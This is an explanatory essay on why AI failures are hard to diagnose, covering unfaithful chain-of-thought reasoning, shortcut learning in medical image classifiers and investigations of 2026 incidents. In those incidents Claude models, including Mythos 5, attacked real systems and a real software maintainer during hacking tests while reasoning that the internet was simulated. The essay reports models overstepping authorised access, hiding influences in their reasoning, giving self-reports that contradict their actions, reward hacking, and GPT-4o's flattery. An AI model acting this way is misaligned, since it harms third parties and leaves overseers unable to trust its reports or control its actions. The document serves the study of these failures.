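The researchers also corrected for answers that would have switched by chance. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. When the hint presented the answer as information obtained without permission, they mentioned it 41% and 19% of the time, respectively. Unfaithful explanations were longer on average than faithful ones, so the models were not leaving out the hints to save space.

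In another experiment, the researchers trained models in settings where a hint pointed to a wrong answer and the training rewarded that answer. The models learned to choose the wrong answer on more than 99% of prompts. In five of the six settings, the models mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time, and they sometimes argued at length that the wrong answer was right. An engineer who read such an argument about a medical question might conclude that the model lacked medical knowledge, when the reward had caused the error.

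These hints were easy to use without writing anything down. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later tested hints that took several steps of calculation to decode, in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). When models needed to write to decode a hint, their reasoning nearly always showed that they had used it. A chain of thought is therefore better evidence about a long calculation than about a simple influence, such as an assumption or a preference, though a simple influence can be enough to cause a failure.

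### A sum done one way and described another

Models can also misdescribe their methods when there is no hint to conceal. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They used attribution graphs, which trace how features inside a model influence its output, and found two paths working in parallel. One path estimated the sum at roughly 92, and the other computed only its last digit, which is 5 because 6 + 9 = 15. The number ending in 5 closest to 92 is 95, the correct answer.

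When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it correctly described the method schools teach: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition from text people wrote, but learned to do addition separately, during training.

The difference would matter if the model made a mistake, such as answering 85. A low estimate would be a more likely cause than the obvious school-method explanation, a failure to carry the 1, because the graph shows no carrying step. If the first path gave 88 instead of 92, the closest number ending in 5 would be 85. The two explanations predict different errors on other sums, and only one would help an engineer find the faulty part.

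Later work suggests that models have some access to their own internal states, but that it is unreliable. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey inserted the activity pattern for a concept into a model and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two models that did best, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time.

### An explanation built on the model's own words

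In the summer of 2026, Anthropic had to explain a more serious failure. Several Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests of their hacking skills. In each exercise, the model had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional target. According to the prompts, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

On 30 July, Anthropic reported three of these incidents and described them as closer to operational failures. It explained that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. The evidence was that Claude regularly called the real internet a simulation in its chain of thought. This explanation was easy to understand, fitted the misleading prompts, and suggested a simple repair, closing the connection.

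The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was more cautious about a separate incident that it disclosed on 4 August. Mythos 5, a Claude model, had acted against real people during a test in which AISI had deliberately allowed internet access. AISI wrote in its *Incident Report* that it could not yet be certain when the model understood that its actions were real, and that the findings so far were mixed.

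By the end of August, Anthropic had begun to change its explanation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) names two faults in the models themselves. One is motivated reasoning, interpreting evidence in a way that protects a convenient conclusion. The other is recklessness, a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. Anthropic still thought the set-up had contributed, and it had not established whether the models knowingly disregarded signs that the systems were real.

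In September, Anthropic withdrew the July explanation and concluded that Claude's reasoning had been biased towards calling the internet simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was real. Anthropic also admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had written, and said it had been trying to disclose the incidents quickly. In Gilpin and colleagues' terms, Anthropic had treated a reasonable explanation as a faithful one.

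### Four ways to check the model's account

The most serious of Anthropic's incidents involved Mythos 5, which published a harmful software package during a run of nearly 1,900 actions. Anthropic investigated the incident with four methods.

Researchers first compared the model's reasoning with the evidence it had received. They showed each output from the run to separate copies of Mythos 5, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model's reasoning clearly described an output as a sign of the real internet in only three cases, about 1%. It described 72% as part of the simulation and did not address the question for the other 27%. The model could therefore recognise the evidence when it saw each piece on its own.

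This comparison is a little unfair to the model, because the copies had not seen the prompt's claim that there was no internet access. That claim was a good reason to doubt any single sign of reality, but many signs together should have outweighed it. Suppose the odds that the internet is real start at 1 to 99, and each output is twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. After ten independent outputs, the odds are:

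(1/99) × 2¹⁰ ≈ 10

The internet is now about ten times as likely to be real as simulated. These numbers are invented, and actual outputs are not fully independent, but the model received far more than ten of them.

The researchers also found five places where the model responded to signs that its environment was real by reasoning that the next step would work whether it was real or simulated. These passages are weak evidence that the model later caused harm out of indifference to whether the environment was real, because it was not considering a harmful action in any of them.

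The researchers' second method was to ask the model follow-up questions. They cut the transcript off at a chosen point, added a question from a human and collected the model's answers. Shortly after the model committed to its plan, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems. The share had fallen to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package. It rose to about 40% after the model's record of its work was condensed for the second time to save space.

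The model's answers also depended on how the researchers questioned it. It admitted that harm was possible 13% of the time in response to an ordinary question, and 27% of the time when the researchers described the question as a private note that the operators would not read. When the model made this admission and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered this to 1–2% or less when challenged.

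Anthropic argues that when two answers contradict each other, at least one of them cannot be an honest report of the model's beliefs. Alternatively, the model may have had no settled belief to report. Anthropic found that the wording of a question affected the answer, and that a general question such as "What's going on?" often got a different response from a pointed question about the internet. An investigator therefore cannot determine what the model believed by asking it once.

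The third method was to re-run the model from a chosen point with edited evidence, a causal test like the simulations with obstacles removed. If Mythos 5 acted because it believed it was in a simulation, evidence that it was not in one should have made it act less often. When the model was about to commit to its plan, adding stronger evidence of reality led it to write that the target might be real in about 88% of runs, up from about 11%. But it took actions outside the exercise in about 45% of runs with or without the added evidence.

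This is the strongest evidence against the July explanation, but it does not show that the model's view of its environment was irrelevant. When the researchers added a line stating that the target was on the public internet and not a replica, the model never continued with the plan by its original route, though in 22% of these runs it looked for a simulated alternative. The model apparently continued as long as there was any room for doubt, so "it believed it was in a simulation" is only part of the explanation.

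Another set of re-runs tested whether the model continued partly because it had already started. The researchers added a message limiting the task to the systems named in the message. When the message came immediately before the model's next action, the model stopped 90% of the time. It stopped 55% of the time when it had taken one turn after the message, and 40% when it had taken three. Without the message it never stopped. This effect does not show in the model's written reasoning, so an investigator who read only the reasoning would probably have missed it.

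Re-runs use edited transcripts and simulated responses, which cannot reproduce the original conditions exactly. The researchers also kept the earlier part of each run, so the model may have continued harmful behaviour partly because the transcript already contained some.

The fourth method was to analyse the model's activations, the internal activity that produces its words. One tool, a natural language autoencoder, generates a paragraph describing what the activations represent at a given point. Mythos 5's reasoning explicitly referred to a simulation at 234 actions, and at 44 (19%) the tool's description indicated the environment was real. A second tool measures how closely the activations resemble those that usually come before a particular word. It detected signs of words of doubt, such as "probably" and "perhaps", at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated,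 compared with 8.2% in similar sentences.

Both results suggest that the model represented doubts it did not write down, but Anthropic considers them inconclusive on their own. The autoencoder can produce false descriptions, so an odd one may reveal something about the model or may be a fault in the tool, the same difficulty Gilpin and colleagues describe. Its descriptions can also be accurate but uninformative. In 4% of the follow-up answers that called the actions harmless, the tool described the model as rationalising, with phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". But the model was writing an argument for continuing at the time, so the tool may only have been describing the text.

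Anthropic trusts the written reasoning and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. For this question, there is a good case for giving the re-runs more weight, because they measure what the model does. Reading and questioning depend on the model knowing why it acted and reporting it honestly, which is what the investigation was trying to find out. All the methods relied heavily on language models to classify the results, so the differences between conditions are more reliable than any single percentage.

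### Different models, different explanations

The July report gave one explanation for three incidents. When Anthropic examined them separately, the three models turned out to respond to different things:

| Model | How its reasoning described the targets | Evidence that had little effect | Changes that stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Simulated | Stronger signs that the internet was real | A plain statement that the target was on the public internet |
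| Internal research model | Part of a replica of the internet | The name of a real company, after which it stopped in 5.5% of re-runs | A statement, inserted into its reasoning, that the situation was real |
| Opus 4.7 | Real, but part of the exercise | A record showing that the target was an established business | An instruction that access was prohibited |

The internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and reached the wrong conclusion. In its reasoning, it classed 31% of the evidence from this period as signs of a real system, whereas a separate copy that saw each piece alone classed 66% that way. When the researchers pointed out this bias, the model at least partly admitted it in every answer. In the original run, the model stopped after recognising the name of a real company. It stopped within ten turns in only 5.5% of re-runs, so the original run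 doesn't prove that the model would stop once it knew the truth.

The July explanation fits Opus 4.7 worst, because the model's reasoning openly described a real website with real users, but the model had not checked whether it had permission to access it. In answers to follow-up questions, it called the target a real company 89% of the time and claimed to be authorised to access it 75% of the time. Adding more evidence that the company was real barely changed how often the model acted on the target (67% of re-runs, compared with 69% without the added evidence). A notice that access was not permitted lowered the rate to 23%, and a direct instruction lowered it to zero.

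Anthropic found a fourth incident in August, involving an early version of Opus 4.6, and has examined it only briefly. This model never described its environment as simulated, but it referred to its targets as part of the exercise in 87% of its reasoning. After making the task impossible to complete, it tried to abandon it eight times.

A developer who accepted the July explanation might have trained all the models to recognise the real internet. This could have helped the internal research model, but it would probably have done little for Opus 4.7, which had already recognised the real internet. It might not have been enough for Mythos 5, which often continued when it wrote that the target might be real.

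### Why there was no single root cause

The configuration error explains how the models could cause harm, but not why they did. Anthropic therefore examined whether Mythos 5's training had rewarded its biased reasoning. Mild forms did appear in training, such as a model arguing that an action kept to the letter of the rules while defeating their purpose. But the share of training episodes with such reasoning fell from 3.4% early on to 2.0% late in training. If training had consistently rewarded the habit, the share should have risen.

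A second possibility is that models learn to assume they are in a simulation because much of their training takes place in one. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model behaved recklessly or dishonestly and justified this by writing that the environment was simulated. It was right about that in training, so the habit would become dangerous only when the model carried it over to the real world. Because these episodes were so rare, it is hard to know how much they contributed.

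A third possible cause is the omission of some training tasks. Anthropic had prepared tasks that rewarded a model for accepting that a task was impossible, but did not use them to train the final version of Mythos 5, partly because of weak evidence that they made models lazy. Later, researchers trained a copy of the model from midway through training on a wider set of such tasks. They scored biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10 in 12 simulated scenarios. The median was 6 for the midway model, 2 for the copy after this extra training and 4 for the final Mythos 5. Anthropic now calls the omission a mistake and thinks it probably contributed.

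This is the best evidence for a cause in training, but it is incomplete. The final version's training also penalised unnecessary questions to the user, which could itself have made the model less likely to stop and check. Biased reasoning also does not fully explain why Mythos 5 was so willing to act. Opus 4.6 had a worse average score for biased reasoning, yet it took a severely harmful action in 21% of runs in a simulated version of the exercises, compared with 82% for Mythos 5.

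Anthropic suspects that reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards without doing the intended task, also played a part. In August it reported that its researchers had deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed environments that allowed reward hacking, and that the model became willing to take harmful actions in simulations. The experiment shows that such training can cause this kind of behaviour, but not that it did so in these incidents, since none of Anthropic's ordinary models behaved as badly in the same simulations.

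The four incidents may have no single root cause. Anthropic trained the models months apart and in different ways, and the models justified their actions differently. An explanation that covers all four incidents, such as "the models were too determined to finish the task", may be true but too general to be useful for deciding what to repair.

### AISI's replays

AISI used a similar method to find out what Mythos 5 had understood in the separate incident. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of AISI's 43 runs with it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the most serious run, in which the model targeted the maintainer of a real software project.

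In long tasks, a model periodically summarizes its work so far and continues from the summary. Järviniemi and colleagues inserted into this summary as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They then either let the model continue the task, with another AI system simulating all the responses, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

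With about four edits, Mythos 5's answers were more likely than not to state that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the test's limits. But even with all 16 edits, it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. The model's answers were correct, but an investigator who relied on them to predict its behaviour would have expected it to stop.

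Six of the seven models in this comparison showed the same gap between answers and actions, but the result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the reasons that models gave for concluding that the maintainer was simulated. They listed 15 types of argument that they considered clearly invalid. In one, Mythos 5 noticed that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant and inferred that the maintainer was an AI. But a human who uses such an assistant would have the same file. The file is evidence for an AI maintainer only if:

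P(file | AI maintainer) > P(file | human maintainer who uses AI)

Nothing in Mythos 5's argument shows that its reasoning is motivated. But the model gave more invalid arguments than any other model tested, including less capable Claude models, so a lack of ability does not explain them. All the invalid arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made it acceptable to continue. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as evidence of motivated reasoning, probably driven by a tendency to complete the task.

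One-sided errors could also come from a general habit of assuming that everything is simulated, rather than from a motivation to finish the task. Researchers could distinguish these explanations with a task that the model would have to abandon if its environment were simulated. A model with the general habit would still conclude that it was in a simulation, while one with motivated reasoning would find reasons to call the environment real. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.7 found a reason to continue without claiming that its target was simulated, which gives some support to motivated reasoning. But Opus 4.7 is a different model, and Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence about causes is indirect.

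A model's reasons can also matter when it does not carry out an attack. In a larger set of 100 simulated scenarios, neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 5.5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outside target, although GPT-5.5, unlike Opus 5.5, sometimes developed and tested attacks. Opus 5.5's reasoning mostly cited the limits of the task or the harm, while GPT-5.5's mostly cited practical obstacles. If these reasons are faithful, GPT-5.5 might deliver harmful code when the obstacles are smaller.

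Replays are harder to interpret when models recognise them. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of the edited replays because it was too aware of being in a simulation, and in the larger set it stated that its tools' results were fabricated in 89% of runs. Opus 5.5 was the only model that did not continue the attack in the replays, but its reasoning more often raised the possibility that it was being tested. Its good results may reflect that suspicion rather than better judgement about harm.

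METR is to review both sets of incidents independently. Anthropic has agreed to give METR access to the transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents, and to employees, who are allowed to share confidential information. The initial agreement lasts eight weeks and can be extended. Järviniemi and colleagues are also sharing their transcripts with METR. Outside reviewers can choose their own questions and edits, which is particularly useful here because the models' answers changed a lot with the wording.

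## Does building for accuracy make failures hard to diagnose?

Anthropic needed several methods to work out why its models had attacked real systems, because training had produced the behaviour without any statement of the reasons for it. A common argument blames this kind of difficulty on building systems for accuracy alone. It has five steps:

1. Developers choose between networks by their scores on test data.
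2. Many networks that work in different ways reach the same score.
3. The score does not reveal which of these ways a network has learned.
4. Nobody keeps a record of the network's reasons.
5. When the network fails, investigators therefore have nothing to compare its workings with.

Strong evidence shows that a network can score well and still have a fault the score doesn't reveal. There is much less evidence that investigators have no useful information after a failure, or that accuracy makes a network hard to understand.

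### How far developers trust the score

In *Faulty or Ready?*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 people who build machine-learning systems and gave them the same invented case. In it, an intern had trained a network to recognise rooms for a company that wanted to help blind people understand the spaces they live in. The participants had to decide whether the network was ready to use. They could see its accuracy, a table of the rooms it confused, and some sample pictures.

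The researchers had built faults into the case. The training pictures were polished photographs from the web, but users would take their own pictures at home. Every living room in the training pictures had a television and no other room did, so the network could have learned to recognise televisions instead of living rooms.

Most participants started with the network's labelling errors and tried to reduce them. Only two worried that ordinary changes, such as darker pictures, would cause errors. Among participants with moderate or high experience of computer vision, three quarters did not discuss looking for hidden faults until the interviewers prompted them. One said, "If something hits 99.9% accuracy, I don't look at the saliency maps anymore." A few never checked which features a network used, because they thought correct labels were enough.

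Other participants were more careful. The experts treated accuracy as a first indication and then examined individual pictures, and some wanted to know whether the network had learned sensible features even when its labels were right. So developers do not rely only on the score, but they often stop investigating when it is high. The interviews lasted about an hour and were about an imaginary network, so participants may be more thorough at work, where they have more time and more at stake.

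### Different networks with the same score

The wolf classifier can show how networks that work differently get the same score. Suppose a network calculates its score for "wolf" like this:

score = a × snow + b × animal

Here "snow" is 1 if the picture contains snow and 0 if not, and "animal" is 1 if the animal looks like a wolf and 0 if it looks like a husky. In the training photographs, snow and wolves always appeared together, so the two values were always the same. Any a and b that add up to 1 therefore give a perfect result on photographs of this kind. For a husky in the snow, the score is a, so a network with a = 1 calls it a wolf and a network with a = 0 does not, even though both fit the training data equally well.

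D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this problem underspecification. A training process is underspecified if it could produce many networks that do equally well on new data from the same source as the training data. They compare underspecification to a set of equations with more unknowns than equations, which has many solutions.

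To test for it, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier, differing only in the random seed, a number that determines the arbitrary choices made during training. They also trained 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on a much bigger set of images. The table gives each network's average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

| Test pictures | ResNet-50 | BiT |
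|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Objects in varied settings | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The copies of ResNet-50 had almost identical accuracy on ordinary pictures, but their accuracy varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated ones. A copy's accuracy on ordinary pictures gave little indication of how well it would do on distorted ones. Two copies also gave different labels to 16% of ordinary pictures on average, and to 51% of the pictures of objects in varied settings. An explanation of one copy's mistakes might therefore not fit another copy with the same accuracy.

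The differences between copies are still small compared with the accuracy they all lost to the distortions. Accuracy on pixelated pictures fell by about 56 percentage points on average, while the copies typically differed by two or three. Underspecification explains why one copy did better than another, but not why they all did badly.

D'Amour and colleagues found similar effects in medical networks. They trained ten copies of a network that detects eye disease caused by diabetes, again changing only the random starting values in the last stage of training. Performance varied more between copies on pictures from a camera type missing from the training data than on pictures from familiar cameras. In two of the copies, the relationship between confidence and accuracy was nearly the same for familiar cameras but clearly different for the new one. The evidence from a network for skin conditions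 was weaker, because accuracy varied between copies by more than chance would easily explain for only one of the four skin types tested.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) similarly argues that many solutions can do well on the usual test data, though only some of them are what the developers intended. Others rely on shortcuts, which are features that predict the right answer in the training data but not in general, such as the snow. D'Amour and colleagues add that the random seed alone can determine which shortcut a network learns.

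### When a shortcut raises the score

In the wolf example, the score is the same whether the network uses the snow or the animal. A shortcut can also improve the score, in which case training reinforces it. Gilpin, Testart and colleagues mention a breast-cancer classifier that learned to recognise the scanner's resolution, which happened to predict cancer very accurately in its data. They consider such problems extremely difficult to find.

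In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), or both, and kept X-rays from a group of hospitals in Indiana for testing. The share of X-rays labelled as showing pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

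They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia than to a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect network gives 1.

| Training data | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on NIH | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
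| NIH | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Both | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both sources had a high AUC, 0.931, when tested on both together. But on Mount Sinai X-rays alone it did hardly better than the network trained only on those, and on NIH X-rays alone it did slightly worse than the NIH network. Most of its apparent advantage probably came from recognising which hospital had taken the X-ray.

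A calculation shows how much that alone can achieve. About 91% of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of those without it came from the NIH. Suppose a program ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one. A random pair, one with pneumonia and one without, is in the right order if the first is from Mount Sinai and the second from the NIH, which happens 0.91 × 0.80 ≈ 73% of the time. In about 25% of pairs both X-rays come from the same hospital, and these count as half right:

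AUC ≈ 0.73 + 0.25/2 ≈ 0.86

Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such a program. A network trained to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from was correct for more than 99.9% of those from Mount Sinai and the NIH. It used a metal token that technicians place on the patient, but most other regions of the image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

The researchers then varied the shortcut. They built groups of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH, in which 5% of patients overall had pneumonia. When the rate was 5% at both hospitals, the network's AUC was 0.739 on new patients from the same group and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new patients from the same group and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. Anyone who tested the networks only on new patients from the same group would have preferred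 the one that did worse in Indiana.

The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia. The network trained on all the data from both hospitals had the table's highest AUC in Indiana, so a network can use a shortcut and still learn something useful. But the experiment is good evidence for the argument, because the groups differed only in how well the hospital predicted the disease.

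DeGrave, Janizek and Lee reported a similar problem in 2021 with networks that detected COVID-19. The networks did very well on X-rays from the sources used in training but much worse on X-rays from other hospitals, and they appeared to rely partly on features outside the lungs, such as text markers. Performance can also fall within one institution. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) tested a COVID-19 network on two sets of X-rays from the same place, the second from almost a year later. The AUC fell from 0.76 on the first set to 0.67 on the second. This drop does not prove that the network used a shortcut, since the patients or the disease could have changed.

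Testing at other hospitals exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut fails there. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat with a chest tube. A network could learn to detect the tube, and it might score well at every hospital because they all use chest tubes. But in an emergency department, it could miss the patients who most need a diagnosis because they haven't been treated and don't have a tube yet.

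Even a network built for a single hospital can have this problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital stored one department's X-rays with the colours inverted. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the X-rays themselves.

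### An update that tested well

The same thing can happen with a language model, although it is scored on a mixture of tests rather than a single accuracy figure. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI, the update had done well in its standard evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests used to decide on the release measured flattery, and OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results. It began to withdraw the update within days.

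Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, uses flattery as an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and thought this had weakened another reward that had been keeping flattery in check.

The case is evidence that good results can hide a failure, but also that such failures are not always hard to diagnose. OpenAI quickly found a plausible cause without explaining the model's internal calculations, because it knew what it had changed since the previous version. But it had combined several changes, so its explanation was partly a judgement about which mattered most.

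### What investigators can compare a failure with

Anyone with a network's weights can rerun the calculation that produced an output, but they lack a description of it at a level where people can look for a mistake. Nguyen argues that scientists in mature fields can usually assign a question to a particular level, such as the cell or the atom. In deep learning, it is often unclear whether a behaviour comes from individual neurons, interactions between layers, the training method or the data.

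Investigators can still compare the failure with similar inputs that the network handled correctly, or compare the network with an earlier version, as OpenAI did. They can also write down what the network should do and check whether it does. D'Amour and colleagues recommend such checks, called stress tests. One might compare accuracy for patients with different skin types, or change an input detail that should not affect the output. Developers can run these tests before anything goes wrong, but only for requirements that somebody has thought to write down.

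*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) describes a proposal for companies to provide "institutional explanations", which cover the design decisions behind a system and what its makers did to avoid bias. If the makers of a pneumonia network had recorded that they pooled data from two hospitals with very different rates of disease, an investigator would have an obvious place to start, even though the record would not explain the network's calculations.

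Developers do not always use the methods they have. In Balayn and colleagues' interviews, only three of the 18 participants tested a suspected cause other than by making a correction and seeing whether the results improved. These three hid parts of a picture, or looked for pictures with only the suspected feature, and checked how the output changed, which is probably quicker than training a new network for each suspected cause. Participants mentioned almost no explanation methods other than saliency maps. They said that testing causes was difficult and that they needed more help with it, so better tools and training could make some failures easier to diagnose without changing how developers build networks.

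### Finding patterns of failure from outside

The survey *Black-box Error Diagnosis in Deep Neural Networks for Computer Vision* (2022) distinguishes between examining a network's inner workings and diagnosing its errors from outside. The second approach involves looking for input properties associated with mistakes. It requires no access to the network's workings, so it directly tests the claim that investigators have nothing to compare a failure with.

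*Towards Accountable AI* (Nushi, Kamar and Horvitz, 2018) presents one such method, Pandora, and applies it to a system that captions pictures. One part of the system listed the words that applied to a picture, a second turned them into possible captions, and a third chose the best. Crowd workers judged whether each caption would satisfy a visually impaired person. They accepted 57.8% of captions overall, but 80% for baseball pictures and 45.5% for a group that mostly showed men with objects such as phones.

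Pandora then built decision trees, which are short sets of yes-or-no questions, to predict whether a caption would be satisfactory. A single tree based on the contents of the pictures was right 59.7% of the time, hardly better than predicting "satisfactory" for everything. Separate trees for each topic were right 75.6% of the time. Some of this gain came from knowing the topic, since workers accepted every caption in the group of vegetable pictures. But the result suggests that the system failed for different reasons on different topics, which a single explanation would miss.

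Pandora also identified a faulty component. The word "cat" was one of the best predictors of whether a caption would be satisfactory. The detector, the first part of the system, detected a cat in 20% of the pictures, but only 3.8% contained one. An engineer who knew this could start with the detector instead of searching the whole system.

This method depended on people to describe the pictures. Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, replaced them with a second network, trained to withstand small deliberate changes to its input, which tends to have features that people can recognise. For each class of picture, their method, Barlow, looks for features that are associated with errors. It reports two numbers for each group of pictures it finds:

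error rate = errors in the group / pictures in the group

error coverage = errors in the group / all errors in the class

For example, ResNet-50 misclassified 30.9% of purse images. When a feature that seemed to represent a buckle was weak, it misclassified 41.8%. These images accounted for 64% of all the errors on purses, which implies an error rate of about 21% for the rest. In a test, all 14 machine-learning practitioners from Microsoft could describe the features for at least one of the two classes they examined, and ten could do so for both. They most often suggested fixing the failures by collecting more training images.

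Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2023), in *PRIME*, start from words instead. A tagging model labels each picture with words such as "grass" or "zoo", and the method searches for combinations of tags for which accuracy is unusually low. A combination T counts as a failure pattern for a class if:

accuracy(pictures with all of T) ≤ accuracy(whole class) − a

In one experiment, a combination of tags counted as a failure pattern if accuracy on pictures with those tags was at least 30 percentage points below accuracy on the whole class, and if dropping any one tag raised accuracy by at least a set amount. For instance, a network recognised 82.0% of foxes overall but only 35.3% of white foxes in a zoo. In a set of 17 animal classes, the search found 132 patterns in less than five minutes. On pictures not used in the search, accuracy was at least 25 points lower for 86% of these patterns, so most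 of them are real, although the new pictures came from the same source as the old ones.

*ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, the 2026 catalogue of language models' mistakes, applies a similar idea to wrong answers in text. Engineers can use all these methods to find where a system fails, but the methods need labelled examples of the failures and words or features that describe what the failures have in common. PRIME ignores tags that appear in fewer than a set number of pictures, so it can miss rare causes. It could easily find something like the hospital marker, but only if the tagging model had a word for it.

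The patterns are also only associated with failures and may not cause them. Barlow's features can come from a network other than the one that failed, so they may describe the pictures rather than what the failing network used. A network might fail to recognise white foxes in a zoo because of their colour, the fences or the distance from the camera. Finding out which would require changing the pictures one detail at a time or looking inside the network.

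### Does accuracy make a network opaque?

Gilpin connects accuracy with networks that nobody can understand, which is a different problem from a good score hiding a fault. The slide titled "The More Complex (Deeper) The Deeper the Mystery" lists ever deeper and more accurate networks, from AlexNet to ResNet.

Deep networks are hard to interpret because of their size and their unlabelled features, not their accuracy. A ResNet with random weights has as many parameters and layers as a trained one and is just as hard to follow, yet it gets almost every picture wrong. Developers chose large networks that learn their own features because they were more accurate, so the pursuit of accuracy led to opacity indirectly.

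Rudin, a computer scientist who recommends using interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes, argues that developers don't always have to choose between accuracy and interpretability. When the data consist of meaningful variables, such as age or income, she says simple models are often as accurate as complex ones. For example, a short list of rules based on age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial tool whose workings are secret. She also objects to explanations added afterwards. Hatherley and colleagues report her argument that an explanation that matched a model completely would equal the model, so nobody would need the original.

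Her argument is strongest for decisions such as loans and parole, where it removes the main excuse for using a black box. It is weaker for photographs and language, where a single pixel or letter means little and no simple model comes close to a large network's accuracy. Hatherley and colleagues also note that transparent models can struggle to match black boxes in accuracy. OpenAI has built sparse language models that are more readable, but they need far more computing power.

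Whether a network uses the right features is a separate question from whether people can read it. D'Amour and colleagues suggest that developers could steer networks towards sensible features without lowering their test scores. This is clearly true in the wolf example, where a network that uses only the animal gets as high a score as one that uses only the snow. In Zech and colleagues' experiment, removing the link between hospital and disease reduced the score from 0.899 to 0.739. Developers judged on that score would have a reason to keep the shortcut, even though it makes the network worse in Indiana.

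Nguyen describes how building for accuracy can also contribute to opacity. It has reduced developers' need to understand their networks, although it does not itself make networks hard to understand. Researchers once needed to understand a method to improve it. Now they can often improve a network by adding data and computing power, and the gains have become fairly predictable, while the search for good explanations remains slow and uncertain.

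### Can proven performance replace explanation?

In a 2017 prize lecture, Ali Rahimi said that machine learning had become a form of alchemy because people used methods that worked without knowing why. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, defended this practice, replying that inventions have often come before the theory that explains them, as the steam engine came before thermodynamics. This is a good reason to keep building before the theory is complete, but it does little to help someone who has to explain a failure in the meantime.

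The philosopher Alex John London made a stronger version of the case in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because experience had shown that it did. London argues that medicine often has to rely on this sort of evidence, and that insisting on explanations could deprive patients of more accurate diagnoses. He thinks the most important thing is careful proof that a system performs well at the task doctors will use it for.

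The X-ray studies show how demanding this standard is. An AUC of 0.931 did not prove that the network would work in Indiana, so London's argument supports testing a system where doctors will use it rather than trusting the developer's own score. Nguyen points to another difference between medicine and AI. AI developers routinely adjust a network until it does well on a test, but practical and ethical limits prevent medical researchers from repeatedly adjusting a treatment in the same way. Even thorough testing shows how often a system fails, which is not enough to repair it, since a hospital can learn that its network misses one case in twenty and still not know which patients are at risk.

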